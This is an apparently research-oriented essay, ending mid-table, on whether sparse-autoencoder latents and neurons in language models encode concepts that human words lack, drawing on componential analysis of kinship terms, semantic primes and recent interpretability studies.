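A latent that fires in several languages may not do the same thing in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for latents that help Gemma 2 begin a translation. They found 22 that fired consistently in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. They then doubled each latent's activation, or set it to zero, and measured translation quality. Only one latent consistently improved translation when doubled and worsened it when set to zero. It had the same effects in all 23 settings they tried, including some with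 languages they hadn't used to find it. In Gemma 3 they again found 22 latents, and one had these effects in nearly every setting.

The same could happen with a reference lexicon. A latent might fire on words for water in 50 languages, and have a direction close to the lexicon's vector for "water", without affecting how the model uses the concept.

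## Can a word's meaning be broken into smaller parts?

"Mare" and "stallion" differ in sex, and "mare" and "filly" differ in age. Componential analysis uses contrasts like these to find the components of a word's meaning. It might show whether a model's feature with no matching word is made of familiar parts. Semantic maps and colexification databases can't show this because they treat every sense as a single point.

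The method of breaking a word's meaning into parts comes from the study of speech sounds. The sounds /p/ and /b/ differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate, and linguists can describe all the sounds of a language with a short list of such differences. In 1956 two anthropologists, Floyd Lounsbury and Ward Goodenough, independently published ways of doing the same for kinship terms, the words for relatives.

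Goodenough's *Componential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, explains the procedure. The analyst lists the people a word can refer to, which for "uncle" include a mother's brother, a father's brother and a mother's sister's husband. The analyst then looks for what these people have in common and how they differ from the people other words refer to.

### Eight English words for relatives

The eight words below all refer to relatives one generation away from you. The example includes only blood relatives to keep it small. Direct relatives are your parents and children. Collateral relatives are related to you through a sibling, either your own or your parent's.

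| Word | Sex | Generation | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | male | senior | direct |
| mother | female | senior | direct |
| son | male | junior | direct |
| daughter | female | junior | direct |
| uncle | male | senior | collateral |
| aunt | female | senior | collateral |
| nephew | male | junior | collateral |
| niece | female | junior | collateral |

Three components with two values each have eight combinations, and English has a word for every one. Changing a single value of "uncle" gives "aunt", "nephew" or "father". Goodenough uses such changes to check whether a component belongs in a word's definition. It does if speakers stop using the word when he changes that component. His definition of "uncle" has five components, because it also has to exclude great-uncles and a wife's uncles. The number of components a word needs therefore depends on which other concepts the analyst wants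 to distinguish it from.

An analyst can also leave a component unspecified. "Parent" is senior and direct, with no value for sex, and "child" is junior and direct. If each of the three components can have either value or none, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The table has words for eight of them, "parent" and "child" cover two more, and English seems to have no everyday word for any of the other 17. One of these is senior and collateral, which covers both aunts and uncles. A latent that fired equally on both would match no common English word, but it would hardly be a new concept.

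"Mother's brother" is harder, because none of the three components separates him from a father's brother. *Le sens de la famille* (2024), a study of French kinship terms, describes two notations, and each suggests a solution. One lists properties, as the table does, so the analyst can add a fourth component for the sex of the parent who connects you to your uncle. The other writes a relative as a chain of steps, such as MF for a mother's father, so a mother's brother is "mother" followed by "brother". Both solutions use only parts that English speakers already have, such as female, male, parent and sibling.

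Order matters in a chain of kinship terms. Your mother's brother is your uncle, but your brother's mother is usually your own mother. Adding a model's vectors for "mother" and "brother" gives the same sum in either order. A test that only adds vectors could therefore miss that "mother's brother" is a recombination, even if its reference lexicon contains the right words.

### Most combinations have no word

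Languages use few of the possible combinations in their sibling terms. English divides siblings by sex. According to *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025), Javanese has separate words for an older brother and an older sister but one word for a younger sibling. In Awajún, a language of Peru, a woman calls her sister *kai*, a man calls his brother *yatsu*, and both use *uma* for a sibling of the opposite sex.

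These words for siblings all depend on three facts: your sex, your sibling's sex and which of you is older. Together, these facts distinguish eight kinds of sibling, and there are 4,140 ways to divide these among words. Boster reports in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* that Nerlove and Romney studied 245 societies in 1967 and regularly found only 12 of these groupings, plus a few outliers. Only about 10% of the societies used the English grouping.

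Boster points out that naming every combination takes many words. With six yes-or-no components, a language would need 64 words for all the combinations but only 12 for the values, such as "male" and "older", which speakers can then combine in phrases. He thinks a language has words for the combinations only when people refer to them very often, as they do with pronouns.

*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) describes the same problem in building a database of lexical gaps in kinship. The researchers found that a list of concepts generated purely from components would contain many that no language has a word for, so they used records of real kinship systems to limit the list.

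### A component that looks strange from outside

On the Fijian island of Moala, *tamaqu* covers a father and a father's brother, among others. *Vugoqu* covers a mother's brother and a father's sister. *Vugoqu* looks arbitrary to an English speaker because it includes one kind of uncle and one kind of aunt but not the others.

Moala society lacks the two intermarrying halves that anthropologists had often used to explain systems like this. Goodenough found a simpler pattern by drawing the chain of relatives for each word. Leaving marriages aside, the rule is to count the pairs of siblings or cousins in the chain who differ in sex, ignoring the youngest generation. The count is one for a mother's brother, because he and the mother differ in sex, and zero for a father's brother. Relatives with odd counts get different words from relatives with even counts.

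People wouldn't need to count along a long chain to use this rule. An odd relative of your odd relative is even to you, much as multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, and an odd relative of your even relative is odd to you.

A latent with the range of *vugoqu* would have a single component that no English word expresses, though English speakers can understand it once someone explains it. The latent could easily look polysemantic, and a labeling model might describe it with a list. Before calling a feature unrelated or alien, researchers should look for components like that of *vugoqu*, which compare two properties instead of adding one to another.

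### How many analyses fit the same words?

Goodenough concluded that the odd-even pattern holds the Moala system together in people's minds. In 1964 the anthropologist Robbins Burling questioned whether an analysis could support this kind of claim. Analysts had noticed that they could sometimes analyze the same words in more than one way, but he thought nobody had considered how many ways were logically possible.

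Four words are enough to show the problem. "Father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" can be split into two pairs in three ways:

- by sex: father and son, mother and daughter
- by generation: father and mother, son and daughter
- by neither: father and daughter, mother and son

Any two of these splits give each word its own combination, so there are three equally economical analyses. The third split has the same form as the Awajún distinction between same-sex and opposite-sex siblings, which depends on comparing two properties. We can't rule the split out just because it seems unnatural and English has no name for it.

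For the eight words in the table, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign one word to each combination of three components. Reordering the components (6 ways) or swapping the names of their values (8 ways) doesn't change the analysis, so there are 40,320 / 48 = 840 different analyses. For 16 words and four components, the same calculation gives about 54 billion. Allowing extra components, or components with three values, adds many more.

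Dell Hymes, an anthropologist and linguist, replied that these solutions aren't all equally likely. An analyst first has to find out which questions speakers ask when they choose a word, and this rules out most of the mathematically possible solutions. That is a good reply to the objection about the number of solutions, but Burling had a second objection. A set of rules can correctly predict which word people will use without being the rules they follow. He called rules that people follow "God's truth" and rules that only predict their choices "hocus-pocus", and thought that analysts could only claim to have found the second kind.

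This second objection seems right. A componential analysis can show that a combination of parts is enough to distinguish a concept from a given set of alternatives. That may be all we need to decide whether people could express a feature in existing terms, but it doesn't show that a mind or a language model builds the concept from those parts.

### Choosing between analyses

One way to choose between analyses is to prefer the simplest. *Maximally Parsimonious Discrimination* (Valdés-Pérez and Pericliev, 1997) describes a program that finds all the simplest analyses of a set of kinship terms, some of which were simpler than the ones linguists had published. Often a great many analyses tied for simplest. *Automatic Componential Analysis of Kinship Semantics* (Pericliev and Valdés-Pérez, 1998) adds two constraints, which usually left only one or a few. For Catalan, minimizing the number of dimensions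 was enough to leave a single analysis, which *Machine Componential Analysis of Kinship Vocabularies* (Pericliev, 2021) reports uses sex, generation, distance and whether the relationship is by marriage.

Simplicity is useful for testing features because researchers can fix it as a rule in advance. But it's a poor guide to how people represent meanings, because they may well store more than the minimum. For example, *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes "mother" as a parent who is older and female. "Older" is redundant, since parents are older than their children, but people may still store it.

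Pericliev (2015), in *On Redundancy in Describing Linguistic Systems*, shows how many analyses become possible when analysts allow redundant components. His example is a published analysis that uses six dimensions to define 13 kinship terms from Niutao, an island in Tuvalu. The word for a grandchild, *makupuna*, needs only two of them. An analyst could add one or more of the other four, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 redundant definitions. Multiplying the possibilities for all 13 words gives 72,930,375 redundant versions of the analysis. The original researcher had tested eight analyses on Niutao speakers and picked a redundant one as the best, but Pericliev objects that nobody could test the rest.

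All 73 million versions use the same six dimensions and separate the same words. They differ only in how many unnecessary facts each definition includes, so the choice of version doesn't affect whether familiar parts are enough to express a concept.

Other researchers looked for evidence in what speakers do. Two analyses of English kinship terms differed on whether "grandfather" is closer in meaning to "father" or to "grandson". Wallace and Atkins had placed relatives on a scale of generations, from two above you to two below, which put "grandfather" closer to "father". Romney and D'Andrade grouped relatives by how many generations away they were, whether above or below, which put "grandfather" closer to "grandson". In 1964 Romney and D'Andrade showed 116 high school students every set of three from eight male terms and asked which term was most different from the other two. The students'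 answers fit Romney and D'Andrade's analysis better.

But Boster notes that the result depends on a small change in wording. Given "grandfather, father, grandson", most Americans pick "father" as the odd one out. Given "my grandfather, my father, my grandson", most pick "my grandson". The word "my" makes people think of particular individuals, two of whom are older men, instead of the relationships. It seems likely that people can use either set of components and that the task affects which one they use.

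According to *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology* (1978), stronger evidence would require a well-defined task, a fixed set of possible responses and a model that predicts how the responses will change when the task changes slightly. Its authors judged that most anthropological claims about thinking fell well short of this. They also noted that psychologists infer mental processes from these changes in responses rather than observing them directly. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can change a model's activations and see what happens.

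### Most words are harder to define than "uncle"

Componential analysis works very well for kinship terms, but its best case may be the pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, which Harold Conklin analyzed in 1962. Hanunóo has eight pronouns, one for each combination of three distinctions: whether the speaker is included, whether the hearer is included, and whether the group is as small as it can be. Boster says examples this neat were rare outside pronouns and kinship. Burling challenged his colleagues to produce a complete analysis of ordinary American names for trees.

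In *Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), Katz and Fodor observed that almost every sentence is new to the people who hear it, so listeners must be able to work out its meaning from its parts. They proposed that each word contributes components, such as human and male, and that rules combine these components into the meaning of the sentence.

*Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) gives a typical example of such components:

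| | man | woman | boy | bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | + | + | + | + |
| Human | + | + | + | − |
| Male | + | − | + | + |
| Adult | + | + | − | + |

These four components distinguish the four words, but they don't define "bull", because a rooster is also an adult male animal. Adding "bovine" would fix this, but "bovine" is hardly simpler than "bull". The same work mentions the standard criticisms that it's unclear how analysts choose components and that the components don't capture a word's full meaning.

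Jerry Fodor later became the best-known critic of definitions. One of his examples was the verb "paint", which can't be defined as "cover with paint" because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders in paint hasn't painted them. Adding that someone must do it on purpose doesn't fix the definition. When Michelangelo dipped his brush, he deliberately covered its tip with paint, but he wasn't painting the brush.

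In "Against Definitions" (1980), Fodor and three colleagues also looked for definitions experimentally. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" has a hidden part in which Mary is the subject of "die". People's judgments of how closely the words in a sentence are related can reveal hidden structure in other sentences, such as the difference between "expected Mary to leave" and "persuaded Mary to leave". Verbs like "kill" showed no such effect. This is evidence that people don't unpack a definition every time they understand a verb. It's weaker evidence that the verb has no parts, because the judgments may not be sensitive to them.

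Prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, offers one way to break meanings into components without exact definitions. On this view, features such as flying and having feathers count toward being a bird, but no single feature is necessary. A robin has most of them and a penguin has fewer. The theory fits many human judgments, but a concept can have better and worse examples and still have a definition. In a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact definition.

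Prototypes also don't combine in a simple way. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. If a model's vectors for words reflect their typical uses, the sum of the vectors for "pet" and "fish" might not match the vector for "pet fish". That mismatch would show a problem with the rule for combining words, because "pet fish" is still an ordinary combination of two familiar concepts.

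Other linguists settle for partial decomposition. They look for components that affect grammar and accept that some of a word's meaning will be left over. English speakers can say "I broke the stick" or "the stick broke". They can say "I hit the stick", but not "the stick hit" to mean that someone hit it. Verbs like "break", "melt" and "open" behave alike because they describe a change in the thing affected, which "hit" does not. This is good evidence for a shared component, even though nobody has fully defined "break". Katz and Fodor's scheme also left room for a remainder specific to each word.

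Partial decomposition is probably the most realistic model for testing features. A feature's remainder would then suggest a new concept only if it were unusually large compared with the remainders of ordinary words.

### Can 65 basic meanings express everything else?

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that earlier attempts to define words failed because they used the wrong components. In *Kinship semantics* (1987), she argues that analysts can avoid both the problem of multiple solutions and the influence of their own language by using only meanings that every language has a word for.

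This is the basis of the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, which she developed with Cliff Goddard and others. It has about 65 *semantic primes*, which are meanings that supposedly can't be defined in simpler terms. They include "someone", "something", "people", "good", "bad", "know", "want", "say", "do", "because" and "not". According to the theory, combinations of primes can express the meaning of every other word.

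The definitions, known as *explications*, are short texts instead of lists of properties. An explication of "she lied to him" might go roughly like this:

- She said something to him.
- She knew that it was not true.
- She said it because she wanted him to think that it was true.
- People think that it is bad if someone does this.

To check a draft definition, the analyst replaces the word with it in many sentences and asks speakers whether the meaning stays the same. If a definition of lying excludes a case of lying or includes something that isn't lying, the analyst revises it. Because the definition is written in sentences, it can show who did what to whom, which a table of plus and minus signs can't do.

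Explications of concrete words would be very long if they used only primes, so the theory also allows *molecules*, which are meanings, such as "mother", that analysts build from primes and then reuse as single units. Molecules are much like the stored concept LIFT in Rule and Piantadosi's account of learning.

To test whether a prime is universal, linguists look for a word, word ending or fixed phrase that expresses it in each language, then try that expression in simple sentences. The expression may have other meanings. In Yankunytjatjara, a language of central Australia, *kulini* can mean "think" or "hear". Goddard and Wierzbicka would treat these as separate senses, one of which is the prime. But someone could argue that *kulini* has a single broad meaning and that the language has no word for "think" alone. If analysts can always divide a broad word into senses, it's hard to see what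 evidence would count against a prime being universal.

Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, poses a more direct challenge to the primes "one" and "two". Daniel Everett and colleagues reported in 2008 that it has no words for exact numbers, not even "one". Linguists have also tested the primes in only a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so the claim that they are universal goes well beyond the data.

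Other critics think the list is far too short. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* discusses a 1975 language-processing program that used 70 basic components, and argues that such small sets can't come close to the richness of ordinary language. It accepts that a finite set could represent meaning, but suggests that the set would need thousands of components. Molecules partly answer this objection, though if analysts need thousands of them, the primes contribute less to the analysis. A reference lexicon with thousands of words avoids the dispute, but it also makes it easier to find a combination that fits a feature by chance.

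Writing explications by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for it. "Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models" (2025) introduced automatic ways to score explications and two small models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to write them. Both models' explications were more accurate than those of the much larger GPT-4o and easier to translate into other languages.

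Researchers could also label a latent with an explication and score the explication like any other label. A good score would mean the latent can be described in very basic human terms. A bad score could mean only that the model writes poor explications, so researchers should compare it with the scores of explications for latents that match ordinary words.

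## Can a model's features be broken into concepts that have words?

A latent's decoder direction is a list of numbers, so researchers can try to break it into parts with arithmetic instead of writing a definition. They have done this using other latents as the parts. To test whether a latent is a new concept, the parts would have to be words, and nobody appears to have tried that.

### Latents that a smaller dictionary lacks

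In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a larger SAE finds new features or only finer versions of the ones a smaller SAE finds. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The first technique, *stitching*, adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures how well the smaller one then reconstructs the model's activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice.

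Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they use a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two directions at right angles. For each latent in the larger SAE, they find the most similar latent in the smaller one:

s(d) = the largest value of (d · eⱼ) / (‖d‖ ‖eⱼ‖) over all j

Here d is the latent's direction, and e₁, e₂, … are the directions in the smaller SAE. A latent is called "novel" if s(d) is below a threshold. The thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, were chosen after exploring the data.

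In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises by 0.589 and the larger one's by 0.293, so the smaller SAE seems to be missing something. But any English speaker knows what "make sure" means, so the latent is "novel" only in the sense that the smaller SAE lacks it.

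The shortcut also compares a latent with only one other latent at a time. Suppose the smaller SAE has latents for "royal", "female" and "young" at right angles to each other, and the larger one has a "princess" latent that is an equal mix of the three. An equal mix of k such directions has a similarity of 1/√k with each, which is 0.58 when k is 3. The "princess" latent therefore counts as novel under the 0.7 threshold, although the three existing latents together reproduce it exactly.

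### Breaking latents into other latents

Larger SAEs can also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the same square. The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement, so a large dictionary may contain many such combinations.

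To look for these, they trained a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE that reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Its input was the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and its dictionary had 2,304 *meta-latents*. On average, about four of these were active for each latent. Here are three examples:

| Latent | Active meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, fame, outer space, Germany, electricity, an initial capital E |
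| Rugby | playing sports, an initial R, Ireland, leagues, actions in general |
| Android operating system | operating systems, mobile phones, cities in California |

These look a lot like componential analyses and have a similar weakness. Apart from the capital E, nothing in the first row clearly separates Einstein from Max Planck. Some of the parts also concern spelling, which would not be part of a definition of rugby.

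The researchers checked the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so one informative description, such as "scientists", would often have been enough to identify the right one.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, even though many of the latents presumably stand for ordinary things like rugby. So it is normal for four parts to leave almost half of a latent unexplained, and this isn't evidence of a new concept.

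### A test that uses words as the parts

The direct test, which is still only a proposal, would replace the meta-latents with the vectors of a reference lexicon. A program would choose k words from the lexicon and a weight for each:

d ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

R = ‖d − (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ)‖² / ‖d‖²

Here d is the latent's direction, the v's are the vectors for the chosen words, and the w's are their weights, which can be negative. R is the *remainder*, the share of the direction that the words leave unexplained. It is 0 if they reproduce the direction perfectly and 1 if they explain none of it. The program picks the words and weights that minimize R. This is a form of sparse regression because k is small.

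For example, suppose the vectors for "royal" and "female" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The best combination is 0.6 of "royal" plus 0.64 of "female", which gives (0.6, 0.64, 0). The remainder is 0.48², or 0.23, so the two words explain 77% of the latent. (The researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero also scored novelty by reconstruction, but with vectors from chess games instead of words.)

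### How much would random words explain?

The vectors in GPT-2 Small have 768 dimensions. If researchers choose k independent vectors before they look at the latent, those vectors will on average explain k/768 of a random direction. Four would explain about 0.5%, and 768 would fully explain any direction. So if there is no limit on k, a lexicon of a few thousand words can reproduce any latent perfectly, including one for a new concept.

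The program searches the whole lexicon for the words that fit best, so chance matches are much better than they would be if it chose the words in advance. The best match among 10,000 random vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a random direction and explains about 2% of it.

| Number of vectors | Share explained if chosen in advance | Share explained by a good choice from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
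| 1 | 0.1% | about 2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | about 7% |
| 16 | 2% | over 20% |
| 64 | 8% | over half |
| 768 | 100% | 100% |

Explaining 60% of a latent with four words would be far better than chance, but explaining 7% with four words would mean nothing, and explaining 60% with 64 words would hardly be worth reporting. Chance matches are weaker in wider models. With 4,096 dimensions, the best of 10,000 random vectors has a similarity of only about 0.06 to a given latent.

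These figures are for vectors that point in random directions, but word vectors cluster by topic, and so do latents. Researchers should therefore run the test on random directions that vary in the same ways as the model's activations. Another useful control is an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights, because the usual summary scores don't reliably distinguish its latents from those of an SAE trained on the real model. If the latents of the two SAEs had similar remainders, the remainders would reflect the method and not what the model had learned.

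The most informative comparison is with ordinary words. Researchers could remove "carburetor" from the lexicon, try to reproduce its vector from other words, and repeat this for a few thousand more words. If "carburetor" had a remainder of 0.6 when reproduced from four words, a latent with the same remainder would be no more unusual than "carburetor" by this measure.

A latent can also have a direction close to a word's without firing on the same text. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that similarity between directions is an incomplete measure of how two features interact. They multiply this similarity by how often the features are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. If two features never fire together, the result is zero, however similar their directions are. So after fitting a latent with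 a combination of words, researchers should check on new text that it fires where the combination predicts.

Even a perfect fit would show only that the words are enough to express the latent. The model may not build the latent from the concepts those words name, so Burling's objection to componential analysis applies here too.

### Combinations that a sum can't express

Some concepts combine familiar parts in ways that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Awajún *uma*, for a sibling of the opposite sex, is a good example. Let a be 1 if the speaker is female and −1 if the speaker is male, and let b be the same for the sibling. The product ab is then 1 for siblings of the same sex and −1 for siblings of opposite sexes:

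| Speaker | Sibling | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| female | female | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| female | male | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| male | female | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| male | male | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In half of the rows a equals ab, and in the other half it equals −ab. The same is true of b. If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of a and b explains none of the variation in ab. A latent for *uma* could therefore depend only on the sexes of the two people and still have a remainder of 1 when researchers try to build it from a weighted sum of them.

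A weighted sum can approximate other rules better. If "green" and "square" are independent and each is present half the time, a weighted sum explains two-thirds of the variation in "green or square" and two-thirds in "green and square". So the test works fairly well for concepts that add properties together but can fail completely for concepts that compare them.

Researchers could also use other rules to combine words and add the resulting vectors, but a lexicon of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. In 768 dimensions, the highest similarity expected by chance rises from 0.14 with 10,000 random vectors to about 0.20 with 50 million. It would be better to try a short list of rules that linguists have already found in real vocabularies, such as same versus different sex.

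### Curves instead of directions

The regression treats each latent as complete, but many latents may be parts of something larger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts with many neighboring values, such as years, colors, temperatures and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces. The days of the week, for example, form a loop.

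They trained five types of SAE on the model, and these generally spread a curve over many more latents than necessary. Each latent covered a short stretch of the curve, often overlapping with others. A curve can be divided in many equally good ways, which may help explain why SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds end up with different latents.

Most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit of a year, which each fire on one year in ten, and others for the decade. Presumably no language has a word for years ending in 3. A latent for those years would be one part of how the model represents dates, but a researcher who found it might mistake it for an alien category.

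Curves can also make the test too easy to pass. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. Then:

Tuesday = 0.80 × (Monday + Wednesday)

This equation has no remainder, so the test would classify Tuesday as a combination of Monday and Wednesday, which isn't what "Tuesday" means. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence that a latent combines the meanings of the words in the fit when those words are its neighbors on a curve.

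A possible solution is to find the latents that belong to the same curve and test them as a group. Their directions don't identify the group, because latents for nearby stretches of the curve can point in quite different directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to separate latents for days, colors and temperatures, comparing the latents' directions failed, but two measures of which latents fire together worked. One of these measures also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This was a discovery about the model, but people already have words for measurement error.

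### Latents that take over from each other

Feature absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a broader one, also makes decompositions unreliable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example with latents for first letters. In an SAE with 512 latents, the "a" latent fired on 96% of cases beginning with "ab", but in an SAE with 2,048 latents, its closest equivalent fired on only 24%. A separate latent fired on "ab" instead, and its direction was roughly 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". So how a latent decomposes depends partly on which other latents the SAE learned.

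*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar problems in SAEs trained on image data. In a proper hierarchy, the latent for tennis would fire whenever the latent for tennis rackets did. The paper compares six types of SAE and finds that most of their hierarchies are only about two levels deep. It also finds a "soft" form of absorption, where both latents fire but a stronger response from the specific one tends to weaken the general one.

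One of Grandien and colleagues' hierarchies put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under a single concept, "pool". The SAE's input came from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and they attribute the grouping to the English word. This is much like homophony. A researcher who looked only at the images might search for a deep similarity between water and billiards, but a comparison with other languages would suggest that the grouping comes from the English word.

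### The search for atomic features

If latents combine or absorb features, researchers would like to find *atomic* features, which don't break down into simpler ones. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to get them by training an SAE and a meta-SAE at the same time. The SAE pays an extra penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how close the reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the reconstruction gets worse.

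On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised the average label score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction was slightly worse. These average gains are modest, but some of the individual splits are more interesting. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too". The new SAE had separate latents for the "too" in "too hot" and the "too" in "me too", for which German has different words, *zu* and *auch*. It also divided "let" into suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

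However, the original "too" latent had a label score of 0.727, and the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174. A latent that fires on all uses of "too" is easy to predict because one only has to look for the word, so a high label score is not evidence that a latent is atomic.

This kind of training also complicates tests of novelty because it rewards latents that are hard to build from other latents. Such latents may be harder to build from words too, whether or not they represent anything new, so researchers would need to compare each latent with others from the same SAE.

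Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic that larger SAEs will find atoms without a special penalty. They assume that each of a model's representations is a sum of a few atoms from a long list. They prove that if the texts are varied enough, a dictionary with fewer entries than atoms must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once to describe everything perfectly.

They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree". Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might save effort by using it for the whole scene. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second invented word and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take less effort if the two often appear apart.

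A second theorem predicts that larger SAEs will recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. A test of this used two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of the directions matched.

Some combined features also split into more specific ones as the SAEs grew. In a small SAE, a single latent fired on mathematical transforms, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. The largest SAE had more specific latents for several of these. By contrast, Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs combined features more. The difference may partly come from how many latents each SAE could use at once. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let their smaller SAEs use more latents at once,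 a broad latent that had seemed to split into narrower ones no longer did. The models were also different, so it's unclear how far these results carry over to models that predict text.

Testing only latents that recur across seeds and sizes would be a sensible first step, because it would filter out accidents of training. However, the features that recur most are the common ones. If a model has new concepts, many of them are probably rare, so this filter could also discard the most interesting latents.

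### Neurons as units

Some of what researchers find in latents may come from the SAE rather than the model. A model's neurons avoid this problem because they don't depend on training a second network. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). That vector is a direction, so researchers could run the regression on neurons too.

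Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He notes that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing", which a comparison grid could make less arbitrary.

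Cammarata thinks that many neurons look polysemantic because of how they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Words can gain senses step by step in much the same way. If neurons generally grow like this, we have more reason to expect a neuron's range to be connected than a latent's, so semantic maps may suit neurons better.

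*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the passages on which it didn't fire were random text, so this is another fairly easy test.

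They could also switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations with only a 2.9% increase in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, what they do together may be hard to follow.

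Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the effects of neurons in Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron makes "John" more likely both when the topic is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, and the neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John. The neuron resembles an ad hoc category organized around a goal, in this case producing the word "John".

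To interpret a neuron's output, they used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique works well for "John", but it could easily miss a neuron's contribution to a concept that has no word. The low figure is good evidence that neurons rarely mix unrelated human concepts, but little evidence about whether they also represent other concepts.

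Neurons and SAEs may each be useful for different parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models pack extra features into overlapping directions in the activations that pass between layers, but don't do this in the neurons. If so, researchers may still need SAEs to find features in those activations. Neurons can also be too coarse, so a narrow new concept might not have a neuron of its own. In the image models that Cammarata trained, smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for them.

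### What a large remainder can mean

If a latent has a much larger remainder than ordinary words do, a new concept is only one of several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
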